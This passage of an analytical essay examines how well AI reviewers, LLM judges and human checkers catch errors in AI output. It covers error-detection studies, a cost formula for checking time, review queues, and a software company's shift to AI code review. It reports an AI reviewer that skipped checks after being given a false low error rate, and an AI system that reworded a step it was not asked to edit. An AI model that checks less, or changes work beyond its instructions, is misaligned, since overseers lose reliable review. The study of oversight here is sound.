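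Litvak didn't measure false positives, meaning comments about errors that aren't there. The best system made about 51 comments per paper and found about seven of the ten planted errors. Some of the other 44 or so comments may have pointed out real faults in the original papers, and some were probably wrong. The eleven systems on his leaderboard made 3,641 comments between them, including duplicates, so somebody would have to sort through about 364 per paper to get the benefit of the 93.

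Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, got much worse results. He put 145 errors, each detectable from the rest of the paper, into 55 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. One edit changed a speed-up of 2.25 times to 2.5 times in the introduction and left 2.25 in the results. The two models found 12.1% of the errors when he asked for an ordinary review, and 22.2% when he told them to cross-check numbers and figures. Neither model found any of the reversed trends in an ordinary review. Half of the reviews written from text alone described figures the model had not received.

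Those models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, were older and weaker than most of Litvak's, and the errors were different, so his 71 and Alharbi's 12.1% can both be right. Litvak's systems date from March to June 2026, and stronger models have come out since. The result on scores may be more useful to a manager. Human referees gave the clear rejects an average of 3.4 out of 10 and the clear accepts 6.8, while the models' averages were between 7.0 and 8.1 for every group. An AI editor then read the papers and the models' reviews to decide which papers to accept. Its decisions matched the conference's no more often than a rule that accepted any paper with an average score of 6 or more. Its written assessments could easily have made its decisions look better reasoned than they were.

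### Why AI judges miss what isn't there

Fox and colleagues found that AI judges struggle to detect omissions in clinical notes. They showed the judges pairs of notes, one complete and one with a single planted error. Across eight simple designs, the judges gave the faulty note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when the error was added or altered text, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing. Guessing would give 50%. Omissions are harder to detect because the note contains no false sentence for the judge to compare with the transcript.

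In practice, a judge sees one note without a perfect twin beside it. Five kinds of remedy failed to make the judges usable under those conditions:

| Remedy | Result on single notes |
|---|---|
| Ask about missing facts as well as false ones | Yes/no judges flagged 40% to 42% of notes with omissions, but also 32% of complete notes |
| Ask for a score out of ten instead of yes or no | Fewer flags of both kinds, with at most 8.3% of omissions found |
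| Ask eight times and combine the answers | Slightly better ranking of pairs, but still no usable detection |
| Tell the judge explicitly to report omissions | Detection rose from 13.1% to 25.6%, but the judge still flagged 12.1% of complete notes |
| Let an optimising program rewrite the prompt | On new notes, the best general judge found 11 of 131 omissions, down from 17 |

Splitting the task worked better. The model first lists the facts in the transcript, preferably without seeing the note, and then checks whether each one appears in it. A system built this way flags a note if any fact it graded as critical is missing. It caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. A single prompt with the same procedure and more reasoning time caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

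How many omissions the program catches also depends on how it combines its findings. When it averaged the results for about 38 facts, one missing allergy hardly changed the score. On one set of notes, the average caught 7.6% of omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% from the same findings at the same false-alarm rate. A factory that checks the pump procedure against a list drawn from the manual should therefore report the missing leak test by name rather than a completeness score of 97%.

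What does a pass from the better system tell the reader? Let r be the share of notes with an omission, d the share of those that the system flags, and f the share of complete notes that it flags by mistake. Then the chance that an unflagged note has an omission is:

r(1 − d) / [r(1 − d) + (1 − r)(1 − f)]

If one note in five has an omission, the 24.6% and 2.7% above mean that a note without a flag still has about a 16% chance of having one, only slightly below the 20% for a note that nobody checked. The flags are still worth having, since roughly two in three would be right.

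These results have some limits. The lead author works for Composo, but the company's own production judge was among those that did badly, so the study doesn't simply promote its product. The thresholds stopped working when the researchers tested notes from commercial products. A judge from a second model family did better with a plain prompt, finding about 20% of omissions with few false alarms, though it still found added and altered text much more easily than missing facts.

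### When models agree

AI reviewers can make up for each other's weaknesses when they miss different errors. Two reviewers who each miss 30% of errors would together miss only 9% if their mistakes were independent, but still 30% if they missed the same errors.

Litvak's results fall between these extremes. Running the same model three times found no extra errors, while adding different models found many. But if all eleven systems had missed errors independently, the chance of every one of them missing a particular error would have been:

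0.29 × 0.34 × 0.40 × … × 0.70 ≈ 0.00015

That predicts that practically none of 100 errors would be missed by every system, but seven were. Several of the systems were versions of the same model, and some errors are harder than others for any reader to catch. Models trained on similar data can also share mistakes, as Möller warned, and a twelfth system might not help with those.

Consistency can be just as misleading, because a confident model may make the same mistake every time. The judges Fox and colleagues tested gave the same verdict on the same note 93.2% of the time, even though most performed close to chance on omissions.

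It therefore makes sense to use several models to collect possible errors for a person to sort, but not to count the models' agreement as approval. An objection from one model gives the reviewer something to check, but if every model passes the document, the reviewer learns only that it probably has none of the errors those models usually find.

### The dispute over automatic approval

Some organisations treat agreement between validators as approval. *Full-Stack Knowledge Graph and LLM Framework for Post-Quantum Cyber Readiness* (Erlemann, Morris and Sathe, 2026) describes a system that maps a company's servers, certificates and other equipment to find those that quantum computers could expose. Scanners propose links, such as "this server uses this certificate", and a language model assesses whether each one is plausible. If the validators agree and confidence is high enough, the system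 adds the link to the map without human review. People review links with low confidence, links where the model disagrees with a fixed rule, and any link that involves a critical asset.

The main argument for sending people only the doubtful cases is volume. The system assessed nearly 4,000 links in one company, and its scheduler checks for new ones every 30 seconds. Assuming two minutes per link, a person would need more than three weeks to review 4,000, long enough for automation bias to set in. Seeing only the doubtful cases at least gives reviewers a reason to pay attention.

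Erlemann and colleagues report that 99.6% of the links were valid and that 0.4%, about 16 links, needed human review. The two figures add up to 100%, which suggests that "valid" means the system accepted the link, not that a person found it correct. They report no independent check, and say that security concerns prevent them from publishing detailed results. People could check a random sample of the accepted links to estimate how many are correct.

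The protection for critical assets can also fail, because the language model helps estimate how important each asset is, and that estimate affects which links people see. If the model mistakes a payroll server for a test machine, the server's links may never reach the queue. An organisation could avoid this by having people write the list of critical assets.

*From Static Bibliometrics to Dynamic Knowledge Graphs* (Hammoud, 2026) proposes a stricter process for adding entries to a map of scientific research that might guide funding and policy. A language model may only suggest entries, and must quote a passage to support each one. Software checks that the entry has a permitted form, that the quotation appears in the source, and that the claim is broadly consistent with existing data such as citations. Experts then decide on entries that are new, uncertain or likely to have a large effect.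 Hammoud recommends this process because language models can invent plausible claims and public decisions need a record of who accepted what.

This proposal has no test results, and it also lets software give final approval to routine entries, so it is closer to the other system than it first seems. The main difference is what the software requires before accepting an entry. Finding the quotation in the source is a real but narrow check, whereas a model's confidence is only a rating of its own answer. Zhang and Li's admission check falls between these, because it uses a model to judge whether a source supports the fact.

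Alharbi thinks AI reviewers can write useful comments under human supervision but shouldn't score papers or screen them out. His evidence comes from weak models, but the reasoning also applies to stronger ones until someone has measured their errors on the task in question. At the pump factory, automatic approval might be reasonable for links between a document and its related parts lists, because a mechanic can easily spot and correct a wrong link, but it wouldn't be reasonable for a torque value.

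### How much a layered gate rejects

*KLEAR* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.5 to write Korean exam questions and then audit them against eleven criteria. A weaker model also tried to answer each question, and a correct answer counted against the question as a sign that it was too easy. GPT-5.5 could revise a failed question once before the same checks ran again. The paper gives figures for every stage of this process, including what people found in questions that the AI auditor had passed.

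| Stage | Questions in | Questions passed |
|---|---|---|
| AI audit and difficulty check, first attempt | 1,964 | 294 |
| Same checks after one AI revision | 1,662 | 329 |
| Human check | 301 | 252 |
| Human check after a further revision | 49 | 35 |

The final set has 287 questions, or about 15% of those that GPT-5.5 wrote. Many of the others failed because they were too easy rather than defective, since the weaker model answered 61% of the original questions correctly. Another 322 passed the automated stage but never reached a human reviewer, partly because the team ran short of time and money.

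The best evidence here on automatic approval comes from the 301 questions that passed every one of the AI auditor's criteria. People still found defects in 49 of them (16%). Most of the 49 had only one defect, and the most common defect was poor readability, so few of these defects would have been dangerous in a manual. But six questions needed knowledge that the project had deliberately excluded, which the auditor was supposed to prevent. The same model wrote and audited the questions, and Kim and colleagues didn't try a different auditor, so it isn't clear how much using the same model contributed to the missed defects.

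Revision fixed 35 of the 49, and the team discarded the other 14. Eight of those 14 failed because the revision introduced a new fault, much as the AI system had reworded step 9 of the pump procedure without being asked.

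## How much review each output needs

Kim and colleagues didn't have enough time or money to review all the exam questions that had passed their automated checks. Most organisations that review AI output by hand will have the same problem, so they have to decide which items to review and how long to spend on each.

### What it costs to check a reply to a patient

Checking a draft can use up the time that the draft saves. Dartmouth's article about a study by its own researchers, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, reports that physicians may spend longer editing AI replies to patients than they would spend writing them. The study, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), estimated the editing without timing anyone. A program compared each draft with a clinician's reply to the same message and estimated how much the clinician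 would have to add or delete. The article makes this evidence sound stronger than it is by mentioning 146,000 conversations. The study used about 144,000 of them as training data and tested the drafts on three sets of 100 to 300 messages.

The best drafts cut this estimated editing by 25% to 26%. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses that drafts will help substantially only when doctors edit less than 30% of the text, and says that editing 75% may take longer than writing from scratch. The best drafts are far from that target, but the measure is strict because it treats one clinician's reply as the only right answer. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as a draft for another clinician's, it cut the editing by only 24%.

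Reviewers sometimes need to replace the main idea of a draft instead of editing it. When a 32-year-old woman taking an acid reflux drug wrote that she felt constantly sick, the AI draft suggested that the medication might require some changes to her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, Mandal and colleagues (2025) analysed computer logs from 75 health professionals in New York between October 2023 and August 2024. The professionals started from the AI draft in 19.4% of the cases where they saw one. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* gives a median response time of 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without, a saving of 24 seconds. For every 100 drafts shown, that saves less than eight minutes in total, and spending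 six seconds glancing at each of the 81 unused drafts would cancel the saving. This estimate is rough because medians can't be added up like averages, and because people probably chose the drafts that needed the least work. The system also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that nobody answered.

Doctors may value drafts even when they don't save time. In an early pilot, Garcia and colleagues (*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, 2024) found no change in the time people spent reading or writing, but users reported a lighter workload and less emotional exhaustion. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, found inconsistent time savings in live use. Most of this evidence comes from 2023 and 2024 models. Newer models may write drafts that need less editing, but someone still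 has to read them.

### When checking pays

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives a formula for how long to check a draft. The paper is an October 2026 preprint by one independent researcher, who prepared it with substantial help from Anthropic's Claude, so it calls for some caution. Its mathematics is older, and comes from a theory of search that Koopman set out in a 1946 report for the US Navy. The formula uses four numbers:

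- q, the draft error rate, is the share of drafts that contain an error that matters.
- k is the mean time it takes to find an error that is there.
- R is the cost of repairing an error the reviewer finds.
- c is the cost of an escaped error, whoever ends up paying it.

All the costs are in minutes. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is:

1 − e^(−V/k)

With k = 5, five minutes of checking finds 63% of errors and ten minutes finds 86%, so each extra minute is worth less than the one before. Finding an error saves c − R minutes. The first minute of checking therefore saves about q(c − R)/k minutes on average, and is worth spending only if that comes to more than one. In other words, checking pays only when q exceeds:

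q* = k / (c − R)

The reviewer should stop once another minute of checking would save less than a minute, which gives:

best checking time = k ln(q/q*)

Suppose that 10% of the drug factory's draft procedures contain an error, that an error takes five minutes to find and ten to repair, and that an error that escapes loses the factory 600 minutes through leaks and recalls. Then q* is 5/590, or about 0.85%, and the reviewer should check each draft for about 12 minutes. If an escaped error loses only 60 minutes, q* rises to 5/50, or 10%. That equals the draft error rate, so checking isn't worthwhile, because even the first minute saves only as much time as it takes.

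A reviewer who follows the formula lets errors through in 0.85% of drafts, whether the AI system gets 5% or 30% of them wrong. A more accurate system shortens the checking, by about 11.5 minutes for a tenfold drop in its error rate, but doesn't reduce errors in the approved procedures until that rate falls below q*. Making errors easier to find reduces both the checking time and the number of errors missed. If showing the manual page beside each figure cuts k from five minutes to two, the best checking time falls to about seven minutes and the reviewer misses errors in only 0.34% of drafts.

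The formula also helps explain why people skim. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a reviewer who skims is weighing effort against benefit, and that shallow review is rational when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. If the factory loses 600 minutes to a leak but the loss feels like 60 to the reviewer, who will never see the pump, the reviewer's best checking time is zero. A reminder to be careful doesn't change that calculation, but telling the reviewer about the leaks might.

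### The cost of trusting an AI system too much

Now suppose the reviewer believes that 1% of the drafts are wrong, when the true figure is still 10%. By the formula, this reviewer will check each draft for less than a minute. Including the repairs that no longer happen, the factory's clock shows a saving of about 12 minutes per draft. But errors now escape in 8.5% of drafts instead of 0.85%, and once the factory has paid for them it is 33.5 minutes worse off per draft. In general, a reviewer who underestimates the error rate by a factor of m, but still checks a little, loses:

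k(m − 1 − ln m)

Overestimating the error rate tenfold wastes only about seven minutes per draft, so being too suspicious does much less harm than being too trusting. A manager who measures only the time spent on each procedure will reward reviewers who check too little.

The factory could stop checking if it had evidence that the error rate was below 0.85%. Lijo calculates that 95% confidence would require 352 audited drafts in a row without an error, because a system with a 0.85% error rate would manage that only about one time in 20. For other thresholds, the number of drafts required is roughly 3 divided by the threshold error rate.

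Even a system with a true error rate of 0.5%, which is low enough, would pass this test only about one time in six. The test also depends on the auditors finding the errors. If they caught only a third of them, as the physicians in the study by Biro and colleagues did, finding no errors in 352 drafts would show only that the error rate is below about 2.5%. The result applies only to the kind of document audited, and it would be unwise to assume it holds for a new version of the AI system.

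### An AI reviewer with a false error rate

Lijo tested an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, for over-trust. It checked short briefs, each with nine figures drawn from three companies' financial filings. In the main comparison, 30% of the drafts contained one planted wrong figure. The reviewer could look up lines in the companies' statements, and its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600 minutes. Nine lookups were enough to check all the figures, so a full check counted as 27 minutes and was worthwhile whenever more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

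When the reviewer's instructions gave the true error rate of 30%, it always looked something up, and no wrong figure got through in 40 briefs. When they gave a rate of 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of the same 40 briefs and sent out a wrong figure in 22.5% of them. Based on the minutes its instructions assigned to checks and errors, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes in errors. The reviewer corrected the wrong figure every time it looked up a line that exposed it, so the errors got through only because it checked less.

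In a third version, the instructions warned the AI reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, but this did little good. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing. A company that copies a supplier's accuracy claim into its reviewer's prompt could have the same problem, and leaving the claim out seems safer than adding a caveat.

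Lijo also found a case in which review was a waste. Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model, made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. Having Sonnet review Haiku's drafts cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write the briefs alone, and neither method produced wrong figures. At a break-even rate of 4.5%, about 67 clean audits would have been enough to justify skipping the review.

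The experiment used one reviewer model, one kind of document and planted errors, and it provides no direct evidence about people. Lijo fixed the design before the main run but didn't file it with an outside registry. A reviewer that does the arithmetic in its prompt is also mostly following instructions, although companies do set up such reviewers this way.

### Where the formula fails

When the AI reviewer knew the true error rate, it made either no lookups or all nine in 96% of reviews, whereas the formula recommends graded amounts of checking. A full check caught every error, so the low, steady rate of missed errors that the formula predicts did not appear. Checking the torque figures in a pump procedure is similar, because the reviewer is finished after comparing every figure with the manual. The formula probably fits better when the search has no clear end, as when looking for omissions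 in a long patient record.

Lijo also ran simulations with other assumptions about how quickly people find errors. In these, the rule for the best checking time no longer worked, and the share of escaped errors no longer stayed constant as the AI system improved. The warning about over-trust depended less on these assumptions. The over-trusting reviewer was never slower or more accurate in the 12 comparisons, and was both faster and less accurate in 11 of them.

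The formula assumes that a draft has at most one error that matters, that repairs never introduce another, that reviewers never raise false alarms, and that they know the error rate. The assumption about repairs has already failed for the pump procedure, where the AI system reworded step 9 when asked to fix step 3. The hardest number to supply is c. An accountant can estimate the cost of a leaking pump, but the harm to a child with untreated ketoacidosis can't be expressed in minutes. The formula is therefore better for comparing kinds of item than for deciding exactly how long to review each one.

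### Sorting items into tiers

A manager who can't measure the four numbers can still sort items by asking what happens if an item is wrong, whether anyone can undo that, and how quickly someone could check the item. The first two answers give a rough idea of c, and the third gives k.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules and sending people any actions that are irreversible or unfamiliar, have a large impact, or reach outside the organisation. For scientific work, *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) proposes three depths of review: automated checks, human inspection of random samples and flagged items, and full human review of high-stakes claims. This table applies these ideas to invented items.

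| Item | If it is wrong | Can anyone undo it? | Ease of checking | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes of a meeting, for the people who attended | Brief confusion | Yes | Easy, from memory | Readers correct it |
| Links from a procedure to its parts lists | A mechanic loses a few minutes | Yes | Software can match part numbers | Automated checks and a monthly sample |
| Torque in a pump procedure | The pump leaks | Only with a recall | Quick, with the right manual page | A person checks every figure |
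| Reply to a patient with new symptoms | The patient may miss urgent treatment | Often not | Slow, from the whole record | A clinician records a judgement, then checks the draft |

As the last row shows, q* rises when errors are harder to find, so the best policy under the formula is to let more of them through. With k = 50 and c = 600, a reviewer who followed the formula would accept errors in about 8.5% of drafts. That rate is unacceptable for medical advice, even if accepting it would be the most efficient use of the reviewer's time. It would be better to make the drafts easier to check, or to have a clinician write the reply.

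*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes RADAR, which Meta uses to score the risk of code changes, review them with AI, and approve low-risk ones automatically. Some kinds of automated change qualify only after 60 days in which there were enough changes to judge by and people rarely reversed or rejected them. This requirement resembles Lijo's clean audits but is a weaker test, because people reverse only the faults they notice. Automatic approval is fairly safe to try in software because engineers can often reverse a bad change within minutes.

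### When every item needs approval

A drug factory can't use tiers to skip approval. Its quality unit must approve every procedure that affects a drug, and the FDA told Purolea to have its quality unit clear any output from an AI agent. Even 352 clean audits don't exempt a factory. By Lijo's formula, its continued checks waste time because they are no longer expected to save anything.

The formula leaves out the better reasons for the rule. Escaped errors harm patients, who have no say in how the factory estimates c. The factory may also be wrong about q, especially just after the supplier updates the AI system. And approval gives the procedure a scope, a fixed version and someone who can withdraw it, which a low error rate does not provide.

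The rule determines whether someone approves each item, but not how long they spend on it. A factory can follow it and still spend 12 minutes on a procedure full of torque values and two on a corrected valve name. It probably should, because an approver who has to review every trivial edit just as thoroughly will soon approve serious changes without reading them carefully.

### What a sample can miss

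Where the rules allow it, an organisation can check a random sample instead of every item. The chance that a sample of n items contains no faulty ones is:

(1 − q)^n

If 2% of items are faulty, perfect reviewers who check a sample of 50 will find no faults 36% of the time. Reviewers who catch only a third of the faults in the sample will find none 72% of the time. For a 95% chance of finding at least one fault, perfect reviewers would need to check 149 items, and reviewers who catch a third would need to check 448.

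Sampling can monitor a process, but it is a poor way to approve individual items because most of the faulty ones fall outside the sample. If 20 of 1,000 items are faulty, a sample of 50 will contain one of them on average, and the other 19 will go out unless finding that one leads to a wider search. An organisation should therefore decide beforehand what a bad result triggers, for instance that one serious error in the sample sends the whole batch back for checking.

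It also helps to keep the random sample separate from items that an automated check has flagged. Flagged items presumably contain more errors, so mixing the two would overstate the AI system's error rate. If people review only flagged items, they won't find the errors that the automated check misses.

### Queues and the pressure to skim

Review also has to fit into the working day. Suppose one reviewer clears an average of 10 items a day, and both the arrivals and the review times vary at random. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time that an item spends with the reviewer, including the wait, is:

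days = 1 / (10 − arrivals per day)

When 8 items arrive a day, a reviewer who can check 10 a day holds each one for an average of half a day. At 9.5 arrivals a day, the average rises to two days, even though the reviewer still has a little spare time overall, because time left unused on a quiet day can't be used on a busy one. If an AI system doubled the factory's output from 8 procedures a day to 16, the formula would no longer apply, because the backlog would grow by six procedures a day and reach 120 after 20 working days.

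In practice, reviewers who are short of time usually skim. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states that the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs must fit within the reviewers' available time. Otherwise, some items get no review, or all of them get a less thorough one. The paper cites evidence from patent offices, where a promotion can reduce the hours an examiner has for each application. Examiners then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are weaker on average.

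*Queue & AI* (2026) uses a model in which each minute spent on one draft also delays the drafts behind it, so a busier reviewer checks more selectively. The same reasoning applies to the pump example. If a minute of checking takes another two minutes from the people waiting, it uses three minutes in total, so q* triples to about 2.5% and the best checking time falls from 12 minutes to seven. A perfectly conscientious reviewer would then let through three times as many errors.

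*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When the load exceeds this limit, the organisation has to slow the flow of items, pause its less important AI agents or add reviewers. The easiest step may be to produce fewer drafts, starting with replies to messages that would otherwise go unanswered.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company through this kind of overload. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output of pull requests within twelve months. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025.

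Total volume grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61. The company coped mainly by moving review to software.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
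| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. This is what we would expect if reviewers were skimming, but it doesn't prove that they were, because a reviewer can read carefully and approve without comment. Among pull requests that received a commented review, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours before the surge, 114 at the peak and still about 73 in 2026. Across all pull requests, the slowest tenth took at least 66 hours or so at the peak. That figure fell in early 2026, but only because more pull requests skipped commented review.

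Rising numbers of pull requests may push teams towards AI review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey and interview study of developers, found evidence of this in its interviews but warns that its correlations can't establish the cause. In popular open-source repositories, 61% of the pull requests that AI agents wrote had no recorded review, according to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), though maintainers may read a change without leaving a trace. In AI research code, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI. The rate for those with such signs was lower, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. This gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, so a few very prolific accounts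 may explain it.

Quality at the company did not visibly decline. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier work fell slightly, and bug fixes didn't follow AI-written changes disproportionately often. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but their measures don't cover outages, undiscovered defects or code that is slowly becoming harder to maintain. Much of the earlier human review may have been catching very little, or the errors may not have surfaced yet. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

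The doubling may overstate AI's effect, because developers chose when to start using it. The researchers' preferred estimate of the effect on each developer is about 1.5 times. Conditions at the company were also unusually favourable, with no limit on spending for AI tools and many new code repositories. Its monthly bill for one of those tools rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months.

He and colleagues advise companies to plan review capacity alongside output, and to decide in advance which changes can skip human review. This company may have ended up with roughly the right arrangement for code that engineers can reverse in minutes, but it adopted much of it after the queue had built up.
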